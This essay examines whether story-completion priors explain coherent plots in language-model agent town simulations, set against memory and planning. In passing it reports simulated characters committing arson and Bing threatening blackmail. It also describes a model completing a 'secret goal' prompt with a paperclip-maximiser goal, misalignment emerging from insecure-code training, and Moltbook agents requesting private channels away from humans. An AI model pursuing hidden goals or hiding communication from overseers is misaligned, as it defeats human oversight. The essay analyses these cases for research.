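# Story-completion priors as an explanation for coherent plots in language-model agent simulations

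## How a simulated town works and what there is to explain

An agent simulation is a shared virtual world, often a small town with houses, shops and a town hall, in which several computer-run characters act and talk to one another over days or weeks. Since 2023 researchers have run such characters with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Nobody scripts the events, yet people who watch these towns or read the logs come away with stories about a party, a run for mayor, a love affair that ended badly or a string of burnt buildings. According to one explanation, the model has learned from an enormous amount of fiction, biography and news how texts about people usually go, and it continues each character's life along those lines. This learned tendency is called a story-completion prior, using "prior" in the statistical sense of an expectation held before the particular evidence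 arrives. If this explanation is right, a town can have a plot even though none of its characters is pursuing a goal. Comparing it with competing explanations requires some knowledge of how a character in such a town does something as small as greeting his son.

### Continuing a text

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. A surrounding program samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. The model computes only P(next token | text so far), so any temper, plan or grudge in the output has to come from the text so far or from the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

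Most of the adjustment to a model's weights happens during pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, change the weights slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The text contains many stories, though the procedure doesn't single them out. A model will predict the next line of a novel badly unless its weights reflect something of how novels go, such as what a jealous husband does with a letter addressed to his wife, or how long a feud runs before somebody apologises.

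In post-training, which comes next, the developers train the model further on examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks with a checkable result, until it follows instructions instead of just continuing whatever text it receives. This stage also affects the model's manner. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), who introduced the simulated town of Smallville in *Generative Agents*, found their characters oddly formal and too ready to cooperate, and tentatively attributed this to post-training. Mei Lin, a college professor, often greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him how good it had been to talk.

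Mei has a husband and a profession because someone wrote them into a persona, the description of a character that goes into the model's prompt (the text the model receives and continues). Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph persona for each of Smallville's 25 residents. The one for Mei's husband, John Lin, describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, the father of a music student named Eddy, and a friend of his colleague Tom Moreno, with whom he likes to discuss local politics. Because the same model writes John, Mei, Eddy and the other 22, we distinguish the simulator, the model that produces the text, from the character, the person whose words and acts the text describes.

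Ordinary code turns a text predictor into a resident of a simulated town. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state. A language-model agent is therefore a program that repeatedly asks a language model what a character does next and carries out the answer.

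### An hour with John Lin

Before the events of the hour around five in the afternoon on 13 February 2023, Smallville time, the program holds two kinds of text about each member of the Lin family.

Each character has a list of memories and a plan for the day. At the start of the simulation, the program split each persona at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a separate memory with a timestamp. It then added everything the character did or saw to the same list. To get Eddy's plan, the program assembled a prompt with his name, age, traits, current concerns and a summary of the previous day, ending with the words that introduce today's plan and a "1)". The model produced the plan by completing this text, listing classes from ten and work on his composition from one to five. Further prompts divided each item into hours and then into pieces of five to fifteen minutes, such as eating a granola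 bar or taking a short walk.

At 4:56 John is home early from work. The game server adds a record of every character and object within a fixed visual range to John's memory list, including one of Eddy taking a short walk. The program searches John's memories, first for his relationship to Eddy and then for what Eddy is doing, and has the model summarise the results: Eddy is his son, is working on a composition for class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. The program puts this summary into a new prompt, along with a paragraph on John's general goals and disposition, the date and time, John's location, and the observation that Eddy is walking. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how.

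The model's answer is that John could ask about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from 4:56 onwards and, because the reaction involves another person, starts a conversation. It uses a nearly identical prompt to generate John's opening words, and John asks how the project is coming along. For the reply, the program builds a prompt from Eddy's side, containing the conversation so far and Eddy's memories of his father. Eddy answers that it is going well and that the walks help him clear his head. The program alternates between the two prompts until one character ends the conversation.

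By the time the model writes John's line, the prompt describes a caring father, a son with a deadline and a garden, and it includes an instruction to ask about the music, so very few other lines would fit. Anything John wants appears in the loop only as words in the prompt's opening paragraph, which the program regenerates as his memories accumulate. Whether anything inside the model corresponds to those words is disputed.

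Turning words into movement takes more prompts. If the model outputs that Eddy takes a walk, the program lists the places he knows (the family house, the park, the café, the pub) and prompts the model to select a suitable one. The model returns the house. The program then prompts it to select a place within the house, and it returns the garden. An ordinary video-game path-finding routine moves the figure there. If an action affects an object, the program also prompts the model for the object's new state. When a character makes espresso, for example, the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Characters within visual range receive the change as an observation at the next step.

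Then comes the filing. The program adds what happened to the memory lists, and for each new entry a prompt asks the model to rate its poignancy from 1 to 10. Later, when a situation calls for memories, the program gives every entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last fetched the entry, which comes to about 0.89 after a day. Importance is the poignancy rating. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1 before adding them, and puts the highest-scoring entries that fit into the next prompt. Two or three times a day, once enough poignant entries have built up, it also has the model draw general conclusions from the latest hundred entries and files those too. The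 system works well enough for small talk to pass from one character to another. That same simulated morning, Eddy told his father, John, how much fun the composition was, and John passed this on when Mei asked about it shortly afterwards.

When Smallville files a memory, the rating prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1, and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model scored tidying a room at 2 and asking a crush on a date at 8. So the program is more likely to retrieve the events a novelist would keep and show them to the model again. Because the scoring includes some sense of what makes a good story, Smallville's memory is not a fully separate alternative to story completion as an explanation for coherent plots.

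Later towns keep the loop but change its parts. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town of the same name whose characters can act only by calling tools, which are named functions for actions such as walking to a place or casting a vote. The program discards any other text the model returns. Each turn starts with a new prompt that contains the time and weather in New York, who is where, the character's profession and personality, relationships sorted from close bonds to tensions, memories, a few core beliefs under the heading "soul", a credit balance, and four needs on a scale of 0 to 100. One need is energy, with a warning in capitals that the character dies when it reaches zero. Another is influence, which a character can restore by getting proposals accepted or writing good blog posts, but also by kissing, flirting, intimidating or punching. The prompt also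 encourages characters with strong feelings about someone to express those feelings physically.

The tool descriptions also contain cues. The description of the arson tool forbids arson as an extreme crime, then allows it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The model is therefore given a motive along with the option to burn down a building, in a sentence that uses the word "character". This supports the story explanation, but the wording cannot be the whole cause. All ten residents of a town had the same tool and description, and in the town where Akkil and colleagues counted fires by character, two residents, Flora and Mira, set 53 of 55.

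### What there is to explain

Five episodes come up repeatedly. In Smallville, Isabella Rodriguez organised a Valentine's Day party at a café, and guests arrived on time, one of them with a date. Also in Smallville, Sam Moore ran for mayor, and people he had never told discussed his candidacy. In Emergence World, Mira and Flora had a romance, which Mira ended, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The two also carried out most of the arson in their town. Mira finally cast the deciding vote for her own removal, which she described in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", according to *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web account of the project.

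Some of this was prompted. Park and colleagues put the party and the candidacy into Isabella's and Sam's memories before the simulation began, and gave Maria, the guest who brought a date, her crush on the man she brought. They left open everything in between, including the invitations, the decorating, Maria asking him out and the guests turning up. Emergence World's personas gave less detail about events and more about ambitions. Mira was meant to run social experiments on the other residents so that she could predict them well enough to "engineer specific outcomes". Flora was meant to control the flow of credits and use them to win loyalty or destabilise rivals.

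The question is what produces the coherence when events in an agent simulation form a coherent plot. A plot is a run of events linked by cause and by the characters' apparent aims, as a reader would retell it. A reader can check a town's log for one, for example by confirming that Isabella invited people on the 13th and that some of them came on the 14th. Saying that Isabella had a goal is a claim about what produced the log. The model might write each invitation because invitations are what come next in a text about a woman giving a party. Alternatively, something in the system might keep track of whether the party is going to happen and find another way if it were not. When nothing goes wrong, both processes could leave identical logs, so the log of a smooth run cannot show whether Isabella had a goal.

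Everyday language hides the gap because we use the same words to tell a plot and to ascribe goals. ThePrint wrote that Mira was sad and decided to commit suicide. The log can contain a vote, a diary entry and a farewell message, but the sadness and the decision are an account of where those came from. Park and colleagues anticipated the problem and explained in a footnote that such phrases are shorthand, that the characters resemble animated Disney figures, and that their behaviour does not imply "genuine agency". This caution is sensible, but they stipulated it without testing it. Emergence AI likewise does not present its examples as causal claims about the underlying models. But according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers behind the project do make a causal claim, that the models were inclined to crime because they had ample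 time to evolve distinct personalities.

There are four main explanations for the coherent plots. The story-completion explanation is that the model has each character follow a familiar storyline, and the characters' lives fit together because the same model writes them all, drawing on the same stories. The memory-and-planning explanation is that the surrounding program keeps each character consistent from day to day by storing events, retrieving them and writing schedules. The third is that the characters really do have goals, acquired from the prompt or in training, and observers see their pursuit of those goals as a plot. The last is that readers find coherence by picking out events that fit together. Akkil and colleagues logged 70,489 actions across five towns, and it would be surprising if a motivated reader could not find a few dozen that do.

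These explanations can all be true at once. For the party, the researchers planted an intention, the memory list carried it to the next day, patterns the model learned from accounts of Valentine's parties may well have supplied the decorations and the romantic date, and the paper describes the party rather than the many other things 25 residents did in two days. The useful disagreement is about how much each explanation contributes, and whether the proportions are the same for a party as for a fire.

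Of the four, goals are the easiest to claim and the hardest to define. Here, a goal is an outcome that behaviour keeps moving toward when the usual route is blocked and the story cues are removed. An incident in Smallville shows why both conditions matter. Users of that town can rewrite the state of any object, and when someone sets Isabella's stove to "burning" while she is cooking, she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. This meets the first condition, but a person whose breakfast burns makes another one in almost any story, so a model that only continues stories would do the same. To tell a goal from story continuation, an experimenter would have to remove the kitchen, the morning and the hospitable young woman, state only the outcome and an obstacle to it, and see whether the behaviour still got past the obstacle.

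The test has limits. It measures only behaviour, so passing it would not show that a character feels or minds anything; even a thermostat would partly pass. Failing it is also ambiguous, since a weak model might be aiming at something and not find the detour. The most awkward problem is that for a character, as opposed to the simulator, the same words may supply both the cues and the goal. Without her persona, there may be no Flora left to test. An experimenter therefore has to remove whatever makes the outcome the expected next event while keeping whatever makes it the character's aim, and in a prompt that describes both the setting and the character, it is not always obvious which sentences do which.

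## The case that the plots are stories being continued

If the plots are story completions, it isn't a problem that Flora's aims and her surroundings are hard to separate. On this view, the sentences about both indicate what kind of text the prompt is, and the model continues a text of that kind. A persona about a woman who means to control a town's money and destabilise her rivals reads like the opening of a thriller, so the model has her do what such women do in thrillers, and neither the model nor anyone else has to want the money.

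### The model and the people it writes about

The idea goes back to *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which Scott Alexander later retold in plainer language on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is none of the three kinds of AI that early writers on AI safety had imagined: an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. In one example, a user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a clever one. The model could have produced the clever answer the first time, but it was continuing a text in which somebody had asked a question, and many such texts continue with a stupid answer.

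janus called such a model a simulator, and Alexander explains the term by comparison with physics. The laws of physics carry any arrangement of matter forward to its next state, including arrangements that want things, such as people, and nobody thinks the laws want anything. In the same way a model carries a text forward, and the people in the text may be ambitious or jealous without the model being either. Alexander adds that a person who had to guess the contents of an old manuscript in Oxford might ring the librarian, whereas a language model never tries anything of the kind. The models of 2022 had no telephone, so this proves less than it seems to. A better argument is that pretraining only ever compares a guess with the token that came next, and a model gets no credit for arranging to have an easier text.

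Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a character can be said to have beliefs and wishes, while the simulator has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They compare the system to an improvising actor, because the prompt fixes only a few things about the character and the rest is settled as the text goes on.

Their demonstration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. After a dozen answers the person gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, such as a teapot. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start. If Mira's motives are also made up only when someone asks about them, a user who asked her why she ended the romance and regenerated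 the answer several times would get several reasons, all compatible with the log.

Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy way to hold a model to one object in a game of twenty questions, which is to have it write the object down where the player can't see it. Town simulations also keep many written records. Once Isabella's party is in her memory list, every later prompt that includes the entry commits her to it. That commitment is in the record, and the model that wrote the entry is no more committed than before.

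### Why the continuation should look like a story

Shanahan and colleagues extend their account from characters to plots by pointing to the pretraining text. Novels, screenplays, biographies and newspaper articles give the model "a vast repertoire of archetypes and a rich trove of narrative structure". The love triangle is a familiar story, so a chatbot whose conversation has taken that shape will start to play the rejected lover. They had in mind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a user and threatened blackmail in February 2023.

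None of this requires the model to copy any particular story. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* (Programmable Mutter), borrows an analogy from Albert Lord, who helped to record illiterate Yugoslav singers of epics in the 1930s. The singers knew many songs, some of them very long. They composed each song afresh from stock situations, such as a council debating whether to fight, and stock phrases that fitted the metre, though they insisted that they reproduced the songs without error. Farrell compares a language model to the tradition the singers drew on, not to the singers themselves, who watched the audience and cut the tale short when people grew restless.

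Lord also noticed thrift in singers, who kept reusing a phrase once it had solved a problem. Farrell expects models likewise to favour common patterns over rare ones. If he is right, a town's plots should be stock plots. Parties, elections and love affairs that go wrong all fit, but researchers planted the party and the election, and journalists also like stock plots, so may be more likely to report them.

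*The Waluigi Effect* (Nardo, 2023), a blog post, gives the most detailed version of the mechanism, in which the prompt serves as evidence about what produced the text. In effect, the model starts with a prior probability for every kind of process that might produce text, such as a chemist writing a handout or a scriptwriter writing a scene, and each line of the prompt shifts those probabilities roughly by Bayes' rule. Extravagant praise can therefore backfire. If a prompt says Jane has an IQ of 9000, the most likely source is bad fiction, where geniuses make stupid mistakes whenever the plot needs one. On this account, the talk of engineering outcomes in Mira's persona describes her and is also evidence about genre.

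Nardo then draws on structuralist narratology, the study of what plots have in common, and half-jokingly writes, "A large language model is a structural narratologist." Anyone who has met Roger and Anita in *101 Dalmatians*, who love dogs and want a simple life with a family, can guess that a rich, cruel woman who hates dogs will appear. A model that predicts text well has to predict this too. Nardo argues that, as a consequence, training a model to have some trait makes it easier to get the opposite trait out of it. The post's title refers to this effect and comes from Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. In Nardo's example, a character called Bob says a little too warmly that croissants are terrible. A reader suspects a tyranny in which Bob secretly loves croissants, and the model's predictions in effect reflect the same suspicion.

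The same reasoning applies to rules, and not only in fiction. A forum rule in capitals against discussing pink elephants is evidence that people there discuss them. According to ThePrint, Emergence AI was most struck that the characters in its towns had clear rules against crime and broke all of them. On Nardo's account this is much less striking, because texts that state a prohibition prominently often include somebody violating it. This explanation can't fully account for the fires, since Mira and Flora's neighbours had the same rules and set almost none. Nardo's evidence was also thin, consisting of thought experiments, successful attempts to make chatbots break their rules, and transcripts of Bing turning rude and never turning polite again.

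### What post-training changes

The argument so far describes a model that has only been pretrained, but the models that run the towns have also been post-trained. Alexander thought this made little difference. "GPT can only simulate", he wrote, so a company that rewards good behaviour gets a model that plays one helpful character all the time. Shanahan and colleagues were more cautious. They limited their argument to models without post-training and warned that, after it, the line between simulator and character might start to break down.

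Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defend a view close to Alexander's in *The Persona Selection Model*, with three more years of evidence. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a large cast of characters, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

One example from Marks and colleagues bears on where a character's goals come from. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the model to finish. The model filled in the most famous goal from writing about AI takeover, in which an AI sacrifices everything to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would encourage such a goal.

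Proponents also cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code that the prompts had not requested. The models then expressed wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training prompts openly requested insecure code. A story reader would expect this difference, because a programmer who slips security holes into a client's software is probably a bad character, while one who writes them on request is just following instructions. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that drives the models' change in behavior and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

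In a simulated town, then, the simulator produces the Assistant, which plays John Lin much as an actor would. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors from unfaithful ones, such as an actor playing Hamlet who adds a plea for higher actors' pay. Mei Lin's stiff manners with her own husband look like a mild case of unfaithful acting.

The Assistant's influence can extend beyond manners to what happens in the text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person flips a coin to choose a task, a maths problem about dice for heads or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The text stops just before the person announces the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants that changed the tasks and swapped which side led to which, it strongly favoured the result that led to the task it prefers,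 while the pretrained model it was built from stayed near even odds.

The coin isn't a character, and nobody in the text was speaking as the Assistant, so post-training had changed the model's account of what happens as well as what its characters say. This matters in a simulated town like Smallville, where the model also writes the new state of an object after somebody uses it. Marks and colleagues offer several readings without choosing between them. The model may have acquired preferences itself, it may have learned to predict a world in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Only the first reading would count against the story explanation.

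They also describe a very similar explanation, which they call "narrative agency". A model might simulate a whole story in which the Assistant appears, and the story might take a bad turn, as *Breaking Bad* does with a decent chemistry teacher. The turn would not come from the character's psychology: "The Assistant does not plan or intend to become corrupted." Mira's course from romance through arson to voting for her own removal can be read in the same way. The story could have been heading there without Mira ever intending it.

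### How a snub becomes a feud

Together these ideas give a mechanism that builds a plot one event at a time. The persona suggests a kind of character, and the first few events suggest a kind of story. The model writes something likely to happen in such a story, the program adds it to the record, and the next prompt then contains more evidence for the same kind of story.

Suppose that John Lin greets his friend Tom Moreno one morning and Tom walks past without a word. In ordinary life Tom is probably in a hurry. In a story about a feud, this is how it starts. To put invented numbers on it, let the prior chance that the record is a feud story be 0.10, and let any given encounter be a snub with probability 0.2 in a feud story and 0.02 in ordinary life. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds:

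odds of a feud after a snub = odds before × (0.2 / 0.02)

The odds start at 1 to 9. One snub multiplies them by ten, giving 10 to 9, or a probability of 0.53. A second snub raises them to 100 to 9, or 0.92. The claim is only that a model's predictions shift roughly as if it did this calculation.

The model also writes Tom's next move, so the shift affects what happens next. The chance that the next encounter is a snub starts at 0.038 (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) and rises to 0.185 after two snubs. By then Tom is behaving like a man with a grudge, although the program doesn't store one.

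Suppose the record also contains twenty uneventful encounters, each with probability 0.8 in a feud story and 0.98 in ordinary life. Each one multiplies the odds of a feud by about 0.82, and all twenty together multiply them by about 0.017.

| Snubs on record | Chance of a feud story, snubs only | Chance the next encounter is a snub | Chance of a feud story, with 20 quiet encounters | Chance the next encounter is a snub |
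|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.115 | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.185 | 0.16 | 0.049 |

The loop doesn't make feuds more common when the record is complete. A model that samples each event from its own predictions, given all the earlier events, produces histories in the same proportions it predicted at the start, with one pair of neighbours in ten feuding and the other nine living ordinary lives. The events in each pair's history are coherent because the loop makes the pair settle into one kind of history or the other.

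The extra feuds occur when the program shows the model the snubs but leaves out the quiet encounters, because nothing can then bring the odds back down. With the numbers above, the first snub comes after about 26 encounters on average and the second about nine encounters later, whereas two snubs in ordinary life would take a hundred. Any two neighbours who keep meeting for long enough will end up feuding.

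Readers of *The Waluigi Effect* had the same argument about Bob and croissants. Nardo had claimed that Bob must eventually praise croissants, because one such line rules out the loyal Bob for good, while no number of loyal lines can rule out a Bob who is pretending. A commenter answered that each loyal line still makes pretence a little less likely, so that from even odds, half of all Bobs never praise them. Another pointed out that a model can use only a limited stretch of text. If that stretch is the last ten lines, and a pretender gives himself away in half of his lines, loyal behaviour can never push the probability of a pretender below 1 in 1,025. Given enough time, Bob will therefore slip, and a single slip settles the matter permanently. Nardo accepted that this wasn't inevitable, since a text can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word for ever.

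Smallville's memory score favours striking events, so by design it drops some of the quiet evidence. A model could correct for some of the loss, because the entries are dated and two snubs a year apart mean less than two in one morning. But novelists and biographers rarely mention that somebody failed to say hello unless something came of it, so the ratio may be much higher than ten for a model that learned about snubs from books.

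In a simulated town, unlike in a chatbot conversation, the same model writes both sides of a feud, so John's prompt and Tom's prompt lead to the same idea of what sort of story this is without any agreement between them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described a larger example, Moltbook, as creating "a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs" (quoted by Dataconomy). Moltbook is a forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in January 2026 and soon contained a religion called Crustafarianism and posts about overthrowing humans. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports Mollick's explanation that the agents write Reddit comments with science-fiction themes because their training included Reddit posts and science fiction about AI.

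Some of the agents also asked for private channels, away from human eyes. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) traces these requests to science fiction and to Reddit users who ask to talk in private. Press coverage from 2017 may be a third source. That year, Dhruv Batra and colleagues built negotiating bots that drifted away from English, and newspapers reported that the machines had invented a secret language. Batra assumes that those reports are now in the training data too, and calls the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". He adds that once one agent posts on such a theme, the post enters the prompt of every agent that reads it and leads to more posts like it.

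Moltbook is poor evidence. Anyone could pose as an agent there, and Huamani reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind the site's registered agents, which the site claimed numbered more than 1.6 million. Kahn mentions an investigation of the three most viral screenshots about private channels, which traced two to people marketing messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a scholarly analysis of the site, starts from the role-play view of Shanahan and colleagues, treating models as "chameleons" that adopt whatever persona the context calls for, so it can't test that view.

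### If nothing is literally being simulated

Several early readers thought the word "simulator" was harmful. A comment under the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* collects some of their objections, including one critic's view that talk of simulating can give "a false sense of understanding". Beth Barnes made the most useful version of the complaint in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. She doubts that the frame adds much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data, and she thinks people should look more closely at what those data contain.

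Barnes gives the example of a prompt that announces a blog post, includes only its title, and asks what the post says about the history of the field. A model simulating a careful reader with the page in front of him would object that there is no post, but the model she quotes described the contents in detail. She attributes this to training data that include many documents that have lost part of their text, perhaps because it was in an image, but still contain discussion of the missing part. Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, adds that a "simulation" corresponds to a spread of possible processes that could have written the text, including a wide range of people, rather than to a single agent.

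The story explanation is compatible with Barnes's correction. It requires the model's continuations to follow the patterns of text about people, which Barnes says they do, but it doesn't require a simulated John Lin inside the model. Her correction also makes the explanation more precise and changes its prediction. A simulated jealous husband would mostly sulk for a while and then carry on, as real ones do. But a text about a jealous husband usually exists because he did something worth writing down. If models predict texts rather than people, simulated towns should be more eventful than real towns with similar residents, even before any memory program starts discarding the dull days.

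A stronger objection from Barnes is that when a model runs on its own output for a long time, errors pile up and the text stops resembling anything in training. Later models may even detect that the text is machine output and begin to imitate it. A commenter who defended *Simulators* had seen the opposite, with threads from early in a long text resolving much later "as if that was always the intention". But the same commenter explains that a person was usually choosing between continuations in those sessions, and sometimes editing the prompt, so some of the intention may have been the person's.

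### The weak claim and the strong one

The story explanation contains two claims, and people often use evidence for one to support the other. The weak claim is that a story-completion prior affects what the characters do, including which plots turn up, who falls for whom, and what a quarrel sounds like. Hardly anybody denies this. Even someone who thinks that memory and planning mostly explain the plots, or that the characters have real goals, can accept it. The paperclips are good evidence for the weak claim.

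The strong claim is that the prior can produce the plot without any goal. Kahn makes this claim about Moltbook, writing that a bot there "probably has no intrinsic objective it is trying to accomplish at all". One of his reasons is that developers train language models only a tiny bit by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. That premise was already doubtful in 2026, since Marks and colleagues report that post-training grew substantially in 2025. They expect that heavier post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, although they haven't so far found their own account becoming less reliable.

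Even if story completion were shown to be enough to explain the plots, that would not rule out goals, because a character with a goal could have produced the same log. One could also reply that a goal acted out well enough is a goal. Alexander makes this point about software in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, where he says that pretending to write a program that then runs is the same as writing it.

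The strong and weak claims differ in what they imply about failure. Someone who wants to run a town tries to avoid ruin, and takes another route when the first one closes. But a story about such a person often ends in ruin, and a model that is only continuing the story isn't trying to save her. The strong claim therefore implies that an ambitious character will walk into a disaster she could have avoided if disaster is what usually comes next, and that her persistence will fade when the cues that made it fit the story are gone. The weak claim implies neither.

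The strong claim also has to explain how a plot stays on course for days or weeks despite the drift Barnes describes. The towns avoid much of that drift because each new prompt includes the persona again, so the model never runs on its own output alone. It is given Flora's ambitions on the last day just as it was on the first. If this is what keeps her story coherent, the code around the model is partly responsible.

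## The case that memory and planning produce the plots

Park and colleagues use Klaus Mueller, a student in the simulated town of Smallville, to explain why their characters need plans. If a program gives the model only Klaus's background and the time of day, and asks what he should do now, the model has him eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00. Each lunch is a sensible way to continue a text about a student at midday, but the sequence is absurd because the third prompt doesn't include the first two lunches.

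The memory-and-planning explanation generalises from the example of Klaus. Language models are "memory-less functions", as van Duijn and colleagues put it, so anything that lasts from one day to the next, such as a promise or a grudge, has to be stored in the program around the model. The method goes back to Smallville, the simulation in Park and colleagues' study, which is still the main evidence for the explanation.

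### How a memory comes back

Smallville's program scores each memory by adding its recency, importance and relevance with equal weight, after rescaling each of the three so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Suppose Isabella invites Klaus to her party on the morning of the 13th, and Maria brings the party up 30 hours later. The invitation's recency is 0.995³⁰, or 0.86. If the recencies in Klaus's list run from 0.82, for an entry last fetched 40 hours ago, to 1.00, for one fetched this minute, the invitation's recency rescales to 0.23. An importance rating of 6, in a list whose ratings run from 1 to 8, rescales to 0.71. If no other entry is closer to the subject, the invitation's relevance is 1 and its total is 1.94. An idle desk that Klaus saw a moment ago gets 1 for recency, 0 for importance and perhaps 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.10, so the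 invitation ranks higher.

Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, so memories of a party that comes up in conversation three times a day stay recent, while memories of an event nobody mentions become less likely to be retrieved. This is how two snubs could outlast twenty quiet encounters in the feud calculation.

Raw memories are a poor guide to who matters to a character. With only these, Klaus would choose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passes but hardly knows. Park and colleagues address this with reflections, which are conclusions that the program has the model draw two or three times a day, once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. The model first picks the three most salient questions that the recent entries could answer. The program then searches the memory list with each question, gives the model the numbered results,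 and asks for five insights, each with the numbers of the entries that support it. It adds the insights to the list with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections can build on them. One reflection was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With such entries available, he chooses Maria, who puts as much effort into her own research.

Plans go into the same list, so a search can bring what Klaus did, concluded and plans to do next into one prompt. Each plan entry has a place, a starting time and a duration, such as three hours at the desk in Klaus's room from nine in the morning. With a plan, he has lunch once, at Hobbs Cafe, and spends the afternoon in the library.

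### From an invitation to a party

Isabella's memories include her intention to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe from five to seven on 14 February. When she meets Klaus, the program can retrieve that memory, and the model writes an invitation. The program then adds the conversation to both characters' memories. The next morning it prompts the model to plan Klaus's day, using a summary of the day before, and the model can schedule the party for five o'clock. At five, the path-finding code moves his character to the café.

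No single call to the model covers this chain. Only the words in the list connect the call that writes Klaus's plan to the one that wrote Isabella's invitation. Without a record, the model couldn't know which café to send Klaus to or when. It might guess from the date that a student goes out on Valentine's evening, but it would have to guess the same place and time separately for every guest.

The chain worked for some guests but not others. After two simulated days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 residents whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor, and checked each claim to know by finding the conversation in which the character had heard the news. Knowledge of the party had spread from 1 resident to 13, and knowledge of Sam's candidacy from 1 to 8. Of the 300 possible pairs of residents, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs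 to 222. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Park said of these results, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." The researchers did, however, write the initial intentions to hold the party and run for mayor.

Isabella's invitation reached twelve residents, and five came. Three of those who didn't come told the researchers that they had conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter who was preparing for a show. The other four said they were interested, but they hadn't planned to come on the day.

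The four agents who were invited and interested, but didn't have the party in their plans for the day, are better evidence for this explanation than the five who came. In a story, a guest who wants to come usually does, unless something happens to stop him. Real people, though, also express interest in invitations and then don't go. Tom Moreno's answer is harder to explain as storytelling. He wasn't sure there was a party, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The program had retrieved the memory of the planned discussion but missed the one about the party, which produced an answer that a character in a novel would be unlikely to give.

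### What the evaluators rated

Park and colleagues' other evaluation tested the parts of the program separately. At the end of the two days, they interviewed the characters with 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For each character, they collected answers from the full system, three reduced versions, and a human crowdworker who had watched a replay of the character's life and answered in the character's voice. Then 100 evaluators, who could watch the replay and read the character's memory list, each ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, Xbox Live's player-rating system.

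| Who answered | What the answers could draw on | Rating | Full system ranked higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | events, plans, reflections | 29.89 | – |
| No reflections | events, plans | 26.88 | 69% of pairings |
| No reflections or plans | events | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworker | the replay and the memory list | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory list | none of these | 21.21 | 93% |

The last column is converted from the ratings, assuming that Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's standard settings. They put the gap between the top and bottom versions at eight standard deviations, but in TrueSkill the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as evaluators are added, so that figure doesn't show how often the top version would win. By the conversion, it would beat the bottom version in 93% of pairings, which is a clear advantage. Access to plans made rather little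 difference, since the version with events and plans would beat the version with events alone in about 58% of pairings.

Plans may have mattered much more to life in the town than the interviews could show. Park and colleagues removed parts of the program only when they asked the questions, after every character had spent two days with the full system, following plans and drawing conclusions. They chose this design because a second town with fewer parts would have drifted into different events, leaving nothing to compare, and they point out that it probably understates what the parts contribute. They therefore never tested whether the characters could hold the party without memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that removing reflection made the Smallville characters repetitive within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues did no such run.

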